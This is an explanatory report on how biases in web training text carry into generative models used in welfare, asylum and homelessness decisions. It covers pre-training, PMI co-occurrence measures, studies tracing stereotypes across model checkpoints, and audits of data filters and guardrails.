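# Training-data bias in generative models used for decisions about vulnerable beneficiaries, and how organisations supervise its effects

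## Generative models in decisions about people who depend on help

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images or other content using patterns learned from a very large collection of examples. The most important kind for public services is the large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In the past few years, public bodies and aid agencies have started to use LLMs in work that leads to decisions about people, such as whether to grant someone asylum or unemployment pay. Most of the text used to train these models comes from the public web, where people who write about claimants, migrants and the homeless vary widely in how much they know and how hostile they are. Training-data bias is a model's tendency to reproduce the slanted associations in that text.

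A beneficiary is a person who receives, or applies for, help from a public body, charity or aid agency. Beneficiaries are vulnerable when a wrong decision is likely to do them serious harm and they are poorly placed to notice it, contest it or recover from it. Vulnerability depends on circumstances as much as on the person. A late payment that only annoys a claimant with savings can cause another to lose their tenancy. Noticing can be the hardest part, because claimants cannot point out errors in a summary they do not know exists. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, does not tell asylum claimants when it has used AI to summarise their cases, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026 by the digital rights campaign group Open Rights Group.

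### How developers make a language model

An LLM writes by predicting the next piece of text. Software first splits the text so far into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model then gives a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If a case note begins "The claimant missed her appointment because she", a model might give "forgot" a higher probability than "couldn't" because of the sentences in its training data.

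The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model. When it predicts badly, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to make the right continuation slightly more probable. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers shape how the model answers. They may train it further on chosen examples of a task, or reward the kinds of answers that human judges prefer.

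Pre-training uses far more text than post-training. Developers used 5.93 trillion tokens to pre-train Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, and 45 billion, less than 1% as many, to post-train it, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). But the amount of text is a poor guide to its influence, because a little post-training can transform a model's manner.

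Much of the pre-training text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that regularly copies and archives the public web. Developers add code, digitised books and other selected material, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), that month's archive contains 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts. Few developers publish their exact mix, but the Olmo team does. In *Olmo 3* (2025), web pages from Common Crawl make up 76.1% of the pre-training tokens and academic documents 13.6%, and most of the rest is code and mathematics. Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks together supply 0.04%. The team kept only English documents from the crawl, so the data include little of what people write about refugees in Arabic or Tigrinya.

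Commercial developers disclose much less. Anthropic describes the training data of Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, as a proprietary mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data (text generated by software). Some companies release "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run, but don't release the training data. Maria Haas, a data protection researcher at Maastricht University, notes that most humanitarian organisations rely on LLMs from a handful of commercial providers and can find out little about what text the models were trained on or whose voices it reflects.

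### Harm and discrimination in a single claim

Suppose a council uses an LLM to help decide applications for emergency rent payments. One applicant is a woman who has been in and out of work for six years while raising children. Her file records three jobs, but the model's summary calls her "long-term dependent on benefits", and it tends to describe mothers in her position this way. This is a representational harm, which means that a group is described unfairly or left out, and it remains one even if she gets the money. Now suppose the officer who reads the summary awards her £300, when the council's rules would have given her £600. If women like her regularly lose out in this way, they suffer an allocational harm, which means that they get less of a good or service than they are due.

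Under discrimination law, the cause of the loss matters. If the same file with a man's name on it would have led to the full £600, the council has treated her worse because of her sex. This is direct discrimination, because sex, like race and disability, is a protected characteristic, a trait on which the law forbids unequal treatment. Indirect discrimination can happen when the same rule applies to everyone. For example, the council might instruct the model to recommend a smaller award for any applicant with gaps in employment. Women have more of these gaps because they do more of the unpaid care, so the rule puts them at a disadvantage and is indirectly discriminatory unless the council can justify it. An employment gap is also a proxy, a detail from which a person or software can infer a protected characteristic.

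An auditor can find a written instruction about employment gaps. If a model tends to describe mothers more coldly than fathers, that tendency isn't written down anywhere, and an auditor will rarely detect it from a single summary.

### Five ways an output enters a decision

Summarising a file looks like the most modest use. Transcripts of British asylum interviews can run to 50 pages or more, and the Home Office has built a tool, Asylum Case Summarisation, that condenses them for the official deciding the claim. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week pilots in 2024. Officials with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average than a comparison group. Specialists read every summary before use and withdrew 9% of them as inaccurate or incomplete. The evaluation found no significant difference in outcomes for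 the most common nationality, but the numbers were too small to test fully across other characteristics. The minister Alex Norris (2026) said in *Asylum*, a written parliamentary answer, that the tool had become operational on 27 April 2026 and that officials must still read all the evidence before deciding.

Accuracy seems to have slipped since the pilots. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the Home Office has checked 203 summaries and that 45 of them (22%) failed. This failure rate does not show whether errors are more common for some groups than for others. Open Rights Group reports that the tool runs on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, so experiments on models of that age are still relevant to decisions that officials are making now.

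A model can also draft or translate what the decision-maker reads. The Home Office's other tool, Asylum Policy Search, answers officials' questions about conditions in a claimant's country by finding and summarising the government's own policy notes. All asylum decision-makers have had it since July 2025. Unlike a conventional search engine, which would return the paragraph a country specialist wrote, the tool produces a new one. A legal opinion reported by the immigration law service EIN emphasises this difference, because rewritten text can omit or alter a fact that is crucial to the claim. The risk is greater with machine translation, since an official who cannot read the original cannot check the translation against it. *Humanitarian Principles and Ethical Considerations of the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, gives an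 example from aid work. The UN refugee agency has tested a generative tool that transcribes and analyses hundreds of hours of community focus groups in El Salvador. The output informs the design of a programme and affects individual cases only indirectly.

A model affects the outcome more directly when it assigns cases to categories. It reads an application or a letter and attaches a label, such as "urgent" or "no disability evidence", which determines which queue the case joins or which rules apply. The UK Department for Work and Pensions, for example, has used AI to pick out letters from claimants who may be at risk. Labelling mistakes are easy to miss because the person whose letter is mislabelled is left waiting, with no refusal to appeal against.

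Nevada uses a tool from Google to draft rulings on unemployment benefit appeals. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* describes the process. After a state employee called a referee holds a hearing, the tool reviews the transcript and documents, checks them against state law and drafts a decision, which the referee must approve. Drafting takes about five minutes and the human review another 10 to 30, while a referee working alone needs anything from 10 minutes to several hours. State officials approved the contract in August 2024, but disappointing accuracy delayed the launch. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong law or failed to use all the documents. The agency's director said it had since fixed these faults. The tool was in use by the time The Nevada Independent published *Wrong answers, faster*, a critical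 opinion piece, in 2026.

The contract required the tool to make decisions that state workers judged correct nine times out of ten. That standard allows one wrong ruling in ten before review. It doesn't limit how unevenly the errors are distributed, so a tool could meet it while making most of its mistakes on appeals from people with limited English.

The remaining route is ranking people, and the clearest evidence about it comes from an experiment. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) used real assessments of homeless households in St. Louis from 2021 to 2024, and ran the models on local machines to keep the records confidential. They showed an LLM two households at a time and asked which should get transitional housing, a scarce and intensive form of help, and which should get emergency shelter. They combined many such choices into a complete ranking, in which a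 household places high if it is chosen often, especially over others that are often chosen. When the number of places is fixed, a ranking determines who gets one, and everyone below the cutoff goes without, whatever their need.

### How generative models differ from scoring models

Homelessness services already had a questionnaire for ranking people, the VI-SPDAT, which over a thousand communities in North America have adopted. It asks single adults 35 questions about things like where they sleep and how long they have lacked stable housing, and a fixed key turns the answers into points. This is the simplest kind of scoring model, which turns a set list of facts into a number. In other scoring models, an algorithm works out the weight of each fact from past cases. The Dutch tax authority used one of these to select childcare benefit claims for checks during the years when it wrongly accused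 thousands of parents of fraud.

A scoring model picks up bias from the agency's own records, while an LLM also brings associations from text that has nothing to do with the agency's caseload. If investigators have checked foreign nationals more often than citizens, they will have found more errors among them, and a scoring model built on those records will treat nationality, or a proxy for it, as a warning sign. An LLM can react to things that a scoring model never receives, such as a claimant's dialect, a name mentioned in passing or the weary tone of a caseworker's note. An agency may also fine-tune an LLM, as Nevada planned to do according to Hoodline's *Nevada Lets Google's Robot Judge Tackle Jobless Appeals Backlog* (2026). If it uses its old decisions for this, it adds its own biases to those the model learned from the web.

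Auditing an LLM is also different from auditing a scoring model. An auditor who has a scoring model's formula can see the weight of each fact, compare average scores between groups and get the same score every time from the same answers. An LLM has billions of weights, which an auditor can't interpret by reading them. Its output is often prose, which someone has to interpret before comparing it, and can change with the wording of the instruction or from one run to the next. In St. Louis, Pokharel and colleagues found that LLMs' rankings were inconsistent between runs, between models and with the scoring systems.

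For these reasons, proof that a fraud-scoring model singled out foreign nationals does not establish that an LLM will write worse summaries of their files. An agency also cannot rely on deleting the nationality field to prevent bias, because a transcript that repeatedly mentions Eritrea can still reveal nationality to the LLM. Scoring models are not a neutral benchmark either, since researchers have criticised the VI-SPDAT for bias against some groups and for oversimplifying complicated needs.

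Findings about the people who use a system may carry over to generative models better than findings about the system itself. In an earlier experiment that Pokharel and colleagues describe, 458 online participants played caseworkers allocating housing, and some of them saw a statistical model's estimate of each household's risk of becoming homeless again, labelled low, medium or high. The estimates moved undecided participants towards lower-risk households and strengthened the existing decision styles of others. Experiments with generated text are needed to show whether a page of fluent prose that gives reasons would sway caseworkers more than a label does, or give careful ones more chances to spot mistakes.

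## How patterns in web text become bias in the model

A language model picks up stereotypes in the same way as it picks up grammar, because both help it to predict text. During pre-training, the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to reduce a penalty called the cross-entropy loss. As lecture slides from Waterloo NLP explain, this comes down to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, the one that really came next in the passage:

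loss = −log p(correct token | all the tokens before it)

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 for the correct token gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.61.

The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation appears in the text. Suppose that 70 of 100 passages about a missed appointment say that the claimant "forgot" and 30 say that she "couldn't" attend. A model that gives these words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61. A model that treats them as equally likely has a loss of 0.69, so training pushes it away from equal probabilities, even if most of the real claimants couldn't attend because they had no bus fare. Passages rarely repeat word for word, so the model has to generalise from similar ones. It learns which reasons writers usually give for claimants' absences in the same way that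 it learns to follow "she" with "was".

A small experiment shows how closely a model's associations follow its training text. In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) trained a model only on 37 novels by ten women of the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, including Jane Austen and the Brontës. They gave it 665 short prompts about themes such as marriage, class and duty, and used a second network to find internal features that responded to each theme. The most stable features concerned gender and kinship, which are central to the novels. Although the model wrote rather incoherent dialogue, it had learned the novelists' preoccupations, which could only have come from the novels.

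### Co-occurrence and pointwise mutual information

To compare a model with its training text, researchers need to measure how strongly the text connects two words. A simple count won't do, because common words appear near everything. Church and Hanks (1990), in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, proposed a measure that corrects for this, now called pointwise mutual information (PMI):

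PMI(x, y) = log2 [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) p(y) ) ]

p(x) and p(y) are the shares of text windows (short stretches of text) that contain the words x and y, and p(x, y) is the share that contains both. If the words occurred independently, p(x, y) would equal p(x) times p(y), and the PMI would be 0. Each extra point of PMI means the words appear together twice as often, relative to chance.

The numbers in this example are invented. Out of 1,000,000 windows, 10,000 (1%) contain the word "fraud".

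| Word | Windows with the word | Of these, with "fraud" | Expected by chance | PMI with "fraud" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claimant | 2,000 | 80 | 20 | log2(80/20) = 2 |
| taxpayer | 8,000 | 40 | 80 | log2(40/80) = −1 |

"Fraud" appears in 4% of the windows with "claimant", eight times the 0.5% for "taxpayer". The 80 windows containing both "fraud" and "claimant" could all come from text that is accurate and not hostile. Some might come from reports of court cases, and others from a charity's page explaining that few claimants commit fraud. Newspapers report prosecutions but not the many claims that offices pay correctly, so true stories can create a misleading association.

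The textbook appendix *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)* warns that PMI tends to give very rare words very high values, and that negative values are unreliable unless the collection of text is enormous. PMI is also much cruder than what an LLM learns, because an LLM takes account of all the preceding text. An LLM might connect claimants with fraud when continuing a tabloid article and with entitlements when continuing a welfare-rights guide.

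Before LLMs, the best-known evidence that software absorbs prejudice from the web came from word embeddings, which represent each word as a point in space so that words with similar uses lie close together. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) adapted a psychological test that times how quickly people pair words. The resulting Word-Embedding Association Test measures whether one set of words lies closer than another to pleasant or unpleasant terms. European-American names lay closer to the pleasant terms than African-American names did. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) found the same pattern with a different word list.

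The distance between words in a model is only an indirect measure of bias in decisions about people. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) review the evidence on such internal measures and note that they may not correlate strongly with bias in the tasks people use a model for.

### When stereotypes appear during training

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) is the most detailed record of how bias develops in LLMs. The team tested over 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. Many came from the 1, 7 and 13 billion-weight versions of OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3. Others came from Pythia, an older family of small models built for research.

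The researchers used two sets of sentence pairs, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. The sentences in each pair differ by a word or two, and one expresses a stereotype while the other contradicts it or applies it to a different group. CrowS-Pairs has 1,677 pairs, including "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same sentence about young people. StereoSet, from which the researchers used 2,106 examples, contrasts an Italy full of lazy people with an Italy full of diligent people. The test is based on the probability the model gives each sentence, adjusted for length, rather than on text it generates. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the stereotyped sentence is more probable, so 50% means no overall preference.

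OLMo 2 1B, the smallest version, gained most of its preference for stereotypes very early. Its CrowS-Pairs scores, rounded to the nearest per cent, were:

| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Untrained | After 130,000 steps | End of pre-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1,677 | 46 | 58 | 60 | 60 |
| Socioeconomic status | 190 | 47 | 63 | 71 | 71 |
| Disability | 65 | 52 | 75 | 75 | 71 |
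| Nationality | 216 | 38 | 51 | 53 | 58 |
| Race or colour | 508 | 53 | 58 | 59 | 56 |
| Religion | 111 | 21 | 43 | 43 | 44 |

Pre-training lasted about 1.9 million steps, so the first 130,000 are 6.8% of it. Nearly two-thirds of the total rise came in the first 10,000 steps, about 0.5% of pre-training. The rows on socioeconomic status and disability matter most for beneficiaries, and the trained model preferred the stereotype most often in those rows.

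The untrained model preferred the stereotyped sentence in only 21% of the religion pairs, although a model with random weights has learned nothing about religion and should score about 50%. The cause must be the form of the sentences, such as their length or wording. A score of 43% after training therefore does not prove that the model is free of religious stereotypes. The change from the untrained score is more informative than the distance from 50%.

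Stereotypes and language skills developed together. The researchers also tested each checkpoint on LAMBADA, which measures how well a model predicts the last word of a story passage. Across 40 pre-training checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, LAMBADA results had a correlation of 0.90 with bias scores on CrowS-Pairs and 0.84 with those on StereoSet, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Two measures that both rise quickly and then level off can easily correlate this strongly, so the correlation alone is weak evidence about the cause.

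A comparison with the training text gives stronger evidence. For each pair of sentences, Yahia and colleagues took the PMI between the group and the stereotyped word ("Italy" and "lazy") and subtracted the PMI between the group and the opposite word ("Italy" and "diligent"). They counted words as appearing together if they were within 40 words of each other. They then checked whether the model preferred the stereotype more in the pairs where the text favoured it more, after adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. They found no such relationship in the untrained models, but a consistent positive one from step 2,000 onwards in both OLMo 2 and Pythia. In OLMo 2, it lasted through post-training. We would expect this if the models were learning stereotypes from co-occurrence, but to prove it, researchers would need to change the associations in the text and retrain the model.

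### Different seeds, different data and post-training

Some of a model's bias is due to chance. A number called a seed determines the model's random starting weights and the random order in which it sees the training documents. The team compared ten Pythia models trained on the same data with different seeds. Their overall CrowS-Pairs scores ranged only from 49% to 53%, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance ranged from 46% to 65%, and those for disability from 65% to 77%. The test has only 72 pairs about physical appearance, so a difference of 14 pairs is enough to produce that 19-point range. A developer who trained one model and reported one overall score would miss this variation. The models averaged 51% on CrowS-Pairs and 58% on StereoSet, so the amount of bias measured also depended on the test.

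Changing the training data had a limited effect on measured bias. The researchers tested 25 models with a billion weights each, which other researchers had trained in the same way on different mixtures of text. Overall scores ranged from 52% to 60% on CrowS-Pairs and from 59% to 64% on StereoSet. No mixture brought the disability score below 67% or the socioeconomic score below 62%.

Removing Reddit, a likely source of bias, from the Dolma 1.7 mixture moved the gender scores closer to 50% on both CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, but the race score rose on one test and fell on the other. The overall scores hardly changed. Quality filtering also had inconsistent effects. When developers kept only the 10% of documents that a classifier rated best, the CrowS-Pairs score rose by 3.7 points for one collection and fell by 1.9 points for another, while the StereoSet score rose for both.

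The lowest CrowS-Pairs score, 52%, came from the second collection after a much stricter filter kept only the 3% of documents it rated most educational. Without the filter, the score was 59%. The StereoSet score fell only from 62% to 60%. Each CrowS-Pairs score has a margin of error of about 2.4 points, so some of the smaller differences between mixtures could be due to chance.

Post-training left OLMo 2 1B's overall CrowS-Pairs score at 60%. To find out whether it had changed how the model produces the preference, the team used a technique called activation patching on OLMo 2 and two other small models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. They ran each sentence three times. The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the word for the group, such as "Italy", which weakened the preference for the stereotype. In the third, they kept the noise but restored the original internal values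 at one point in the network. They then measured how much of the lost preference came back:

recovery = (restored preference − noisy preference) / (normal preference − noisy preference)

Values taken from the model before post-training restored the preference in the post-trained version about as well as that version's own values did. Values from the post-trained version worked similarly well in the earlier one. At the first layer, where the researchers compared the two sources closely, recovery differed by no more than 0.024 on a scale from 0 (no recovery) to 1 (full recovery).

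Post-training seems to leave the mechanisms behind these associations mostly in place, as might be expected given that it barely changed the models' weights. The strength of the preferences changed slightly. Stereotypes about professions became 14% stronger in OLMo 2, 10% stronger in Qwen2.5 and 9% weaker in Llama 3.2, although the decrease in Llama could be due to chance.

Developers probably can't get rid of a model's stereotypes by removing any single part of it. D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, searched GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 for the internal units that best distinguished stereotyped sentences from their opposites. Switching those units off hardly changed how likely the models were to produce stereotypes. D'Souza also describes a more successful experiment on larger components, in which Yang and colleagues suppressed a few "attention heads", the parts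 that pass information between words, and lowered measured bias with little loss of ability.

Yahia and colleagues conclude that developers need to tackle bias during pre-training. Their post-training results support this only in part, and their results on data don't show a dependable way to do it. The patching experiments covered models with at most 1.5 billion weights, and no model in the study had more than 13 billion, far fewer than the largest models now in use. The main tests also measure which sentence a model assigns a higher probability, but a post-trained model may never write that sentence, or an association may appear in one kind of answer and not in another.

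The team tried a question-answering test, BBQ, but the two smaller OLMo 2 models favoured particular answer letters whatever the question. This pushed their bias scores towards zero, which an auditor could easily mistake for fairness. The study did not include any case files, awards or refusals.

### Three sources of bias in the text

Hostile or stereotyped writing is the most obvious source of bias. When people repeatedly describe a group as lazy or dishonest, the model learns to predict those words. *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (Kotek, Dockum and Sun, 2023) reports signs of this in the chatbots of the time. The researchers gave the models sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two workers. The models were three to six times as likely to choose the worker whose job fitted the stereotype for that gender. Their choices were closer to people's beliefs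 about who does which job than to the official statistics, as expected of models that learn from what people write. When asked for reasons, the models gave explanations that were factually wrong and probably obscured the real reasons for their choices.

Scarce text causes a different problem. If few people write about a group, or hardly anyone in the group writes online, a handful of documents can determine what the model associates with it. In the invented collection of a million windows, the name of a small refugee community might appear in 50. If four of those also contain "fraud", all from one news story about a forged document, the PMI is 3, higher than the figure for "claimant". Without the story, there would be no association. When a model is trained almost entirely on English, as Olmo 3 was, its training data contains little other text about many such communities.

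Web text also underrepresents some large groups. Thaler and colleagues searched Dolma, the text used to train the first OLMo models, for 220 occupations and counted the male and female words in the same sentences. Only 28 of the occupations appeared more often with female words, led by "homemaker" at 85%. The text underrepresented women relative to their share of these jobs in US labour statistics.

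The last source of bias is accurate text about an unequal world. *FinGPT* (2023) describes a test in which a Finnish model completed sentences such as "The name of the nurse was" for a range of occupations. The split between male and female names broadly matched Finland's labour statistics.

A pattern that is accurate for a group can still lead a caseworker to a wrong decision about one person. If a woman's benefit file shows an 18-month gap in employment and gives no reason, a model that has learned from accurate text may describe the gap as time spent raising children. That will often be right, but if this woman was having treatment for cancer, the mistake could cost her a disability payment.

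A single association can come from all of these sources, and they need different remedies. Deleting abusive pages would not change the pattern in the Finnish model, and it might leave even less text about a rarely documented group if those pages were among the few that mention it.

### Copying a pattern and amplifying it

A model copies a pattern when its output is as lopsided as its training text, and amplifies the pattern when its output is more lopsided. If 70% of the training texts about missed appointments blame the claimant, the model is copying when 70% of its summaries of missed appointments do the same, and amplifying when 90% do.

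Thaler and colleagues tested for amplification by comparing Dolma, the training text, with more than three million long-form responses from OLMo 7B and two post-trained versions of it. They used neutral openings like "On a typical day, the [occupation]", and some positive and negative ones. The pre-trained model made existing imbalances somewhat worse. In management jobs, the average distance from an even split between men and women was 30 percentage points in the training text and 35 in the model's output. In construction, it was 37 in the training text and 43 in the output.

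The way the software picks tokens can be enough to amplify a pattern. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If p is the model's probability for a token and T is the temperature, the software picks that token with a probability proportional to p^(1/T). Suppose a model gives "forgot" a probability of 0.6 and "couldn't" 0.4. At a temperature of 1, it writes "forgot" 60% of the time. At 0.5, it does so 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69%, of the time. As the temperature approaches 0, the software always takes the most probable token, which teaching slides from Vassar College (2025) call greedy prediction, so "forgot" appears every time.

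An agency might reasonably choose a temperature of 0 so that the same file is more likely to produce the same summary. But this can also turn a modest majority in the training text into a uniform description. The effect may be small at more ordinary settings. Thaler and colleagues tried a temperature of 0.7 and two other common ways of limiting randomness, and these made little practical difference to the share of women in the output. They did not test greedy prediction (a temperature of 0).

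Amplification is also easy to mismeasure. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) compared pictures made by Stable Diffusion with the captions in its training data. At first the model seemed to amplify gender stereotypes by 12.6% on average. But the researchers could not attribute the whole difference to the model, because people who write captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected, as in "female mechanic", while the test prompts named only the occupation. Similar mismatches can arise with text, because the opening sentence a researcher gives a model is rarely typical of the documents in which an occupation appears.

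Post-training can push a pattern in the opposite direction. In the experiments by Thaler and colleagues, the most heavily post-trained version of OLMo over-represented women in most occupations. It came closer to an even split in computing and mathematics, but in healthcare support jobs its average distance from an even split grew from 2 points to 37.

Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, found a similar shift in Olmo 3. They asked for stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating the worker's gender. After the last stage of post-training, the odds that the model made the worker a woman were about three times as high as before post-training. Yet the examples used in the first stage contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and they mostly associated the 15 occupations with men. Word counts from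 the training data would therefore not have predicted the size of the shift, and for most of the occupations they would have predicted the wrong direction. The old stereotypes persisted in relative terms, because the occupations that the model had linked most strongly with men stayed the most male.

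## What data filtering and later training change

Developers of language models discard most of the text that web crawlers collect, and their filters remove some groups' writing more often than others'. A lot of prejudiced text still gets through, and developers use post-training to stop the finished model from expressing those prejudices.

The best-documented early example of filtering is the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), which Google researchers made from the April 2019 Common Crawl archive and used to train a model called T5. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with the unfiltered English pages from the same archive, which contain 1.4 trillion tokens. C4 kept 156 billion of them, or 11%.

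### The steps of a filtering pipeline

A pipeline usually starts with language detection. Software estimates the probability that a page is in the language the developers want, and C4 kept a page only if the estimate for English was at least 0.99. A page that switches between English and Somali could easily score below that.

Quality rules then filter text by its form. C4's developers deleted every line that had fewer than three words or did not end in a punctuation mark, and discarded pages with fewer than five sentences. These rules remove menus and buttons, but they also remove an unpunctuated post on a benefits forum, regardless of its content.

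Next, developers often apply a word list. C4's developers discarded every page that contained a word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which was first used to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. Other developers block web addresses instead. The adult-content filter for OSCAR 22.01, a multilingual collection, relies on a list of about 3.7 million entries that schools use to control internet access, according to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022). An address list avoids discarding health pages for their vocabulary, but it can discard harmless pages that share a site with adult material.

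A toxicity classifier is a small model trained on comments that people labelled as abusive or acceptable. It scores each passage, and developers remove those that score above a threshold. Unlike a word list, it can take account of context, but it also learns the labellers' prejudices about which groups sound abusive.

Quality classifiers score how closely a page resembles text that the developers consider good. For GPT-3, OpenAI kept the Common Crawl pages that were most like documents in other collections. Dodge and colleagues note that this filtering and the removal of duplicates cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. The strict "educational" filter in the experiments by Yahia and colleagues is a similar classifier. If the examples of good text are mostly reference works and edited articles, a classifier may give a low score to a claimant's account of being evicted.

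### What the C4 word list removed

Dodge and colleagues also produced a version of C4 without applying the word list, to see what it had removed. The list removed 8% of the pages but 21% of the tokens, presumably because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word. They grouped a sample of 100,000 removed pages by topic, and only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups were about medicine, science, law or politics.

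Among the identity terms the researchers checked, those for sexual orientation were most strongly associated with removal. In a small sample they read, 22% of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual. Most of the removals in the sample therefore matched the list's purpose, but the list also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

The researchers then estimated whose English the list had removed, using a statistical model trained on 60 million tweets and census data to identify wording typical of different ethnic groups. The list removed 42% of the pages classed as African American English (a dialect with its own consistent grammar), 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, and 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned English.

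African American English made up only 0.07% of the pages left in C4. The word list explains just part of this, since the share would have been about 0.11% without it, based on the removal rates. The rest of the scarcity must come from the crawl, the other filters or the dialect model, which was trained on tweets and may miss the dialect in longer, more edited pages. The dialect is scarce in other collections too, and *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) puts its share at between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets.

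Text can be prejudiced without containing any of the listed words. Dodge and colleagues counted positive and negative words in C4 paragraphs that mention Jewish or Arab people. Near "Jewish", 73.2% of these words were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". A question-answering model based on T5 also favoured Jewish people over Arab people when it had to guess, for example, whether an Arab woman or a Jewish woman was a bad driver. This match does not prove that the text caused the model's bias. The gap in the text also depended on the source, with a difference of 4.5 percentage points in *New York Times* articles and none in Al Jazeera articles.

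### How removing abuse removes a group's own speech

A group's own writing often contains the words a filter screens for. People reclaim slurs, survivors quote what an abuser said to them, and sexual health advice names parts of the body. So a filter that removes a lot of abuse can still leave a group worse represented than before.

Suppose that 1,000 web pages mention people who sleep rough (the numbers are invented). Contemptuous strangers wrote 200 of them, people who have slept rough wrote 50, and journalists, charities and others wrote the rest. A filter that blocks pages containing listed words removes 60 of the contemptuous pages (30%) because they contain swearing, and 30 of the first-hand accounts (60%) because the writers quote insults they have heard. This raises the number of contemptuous pages for every first-hand account from four to seven.

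### The June 2026 audit of filters and guardrails

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four filters on sentences from 102,727 English documents in a 2024 Common Crawl archive. Two of the filters are word lists. Hatebase lists slurs, and Shutterstock lists the mostly sexual words that C4's developers used. The other two, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT, score text for toxicity or hate. The paper also tested three guardrails, Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and a research model called MD-Judge. Guardrails are models that check prompts and answers while people use a system and block any they classify as unsafe.

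The table gives the percentage of sentences mentioning each group that each system flagged. "Cisgender" means not transgender.

| System | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Men | Women | Central Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase (filter) | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| Shutterstock (filter) | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 | 99.3 |
| Dolma (filter) | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 | 8.1 |
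| HateBERT (filter) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Llama Guard (guardrail) | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 | 95.9 |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 | 98.7 |

These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. Of the flagged sentences about transgender people, the Shutterstock list caught about three-quarters. This doesn't mean that the list would remove three-quarters of everything on the web about transgender people.

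Of the filters, only the Shutterstock list flagged transgender people more often than cisgender people. Hatebase flagged them less often, and the two classifiers hardly distinguished between the groups, so the paper's conclusion that all the filters and guardrails over-flag marginalised groups goes further than its results. The guardrails did consistently flag transgender people more often, and of all the filters, their decisions overlapped most with the Shutterstock list. Text about transgender claimants could therefore be both scarce in a model's training data and more likely to trigger a guardrail when a caseworker uses the model.

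The Shutterstock filter flagged 99.3% of the sentences about Central Americans, whose region includes Mexico in this audit, while the slur list and HateBERT flagged almost none. Figures this extreme need a separate explanation. Many of the sentences may come from similar pages, such as adult sites that sort people by nationality. The margins of error would not reveal this because they treat every sentence as independent. If so, the filter may be working as intended, and the more worrying finding is how people write about Central Americans online.

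Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students to judge 500 of the sentences, weighing the harm of keeping each one against the harm of removing it. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that filters flagged and 91.3% of those that guardrails flagged. They valued some for practical information, such as a description of how doctors examine warts, which Dolma's classifier had flagged. These figures aren't a general error rate for filters, because the team deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and two students can't represent the range of opinion about what is harmful. The students gave the same answer 85% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after accounting for chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.46, where 1 is perfect).

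In the audit, all three guardrails flagged a sentence accusing a political party of "using the guise of asylum" to bring large numbers of foreigners into the country. None of the filters did, because the sentence contains no slur or sexual word. A developer might have good reason to keep political opinions like this one in the training data, but a model trained on thousands of them will learn to associate asylum with deceit.

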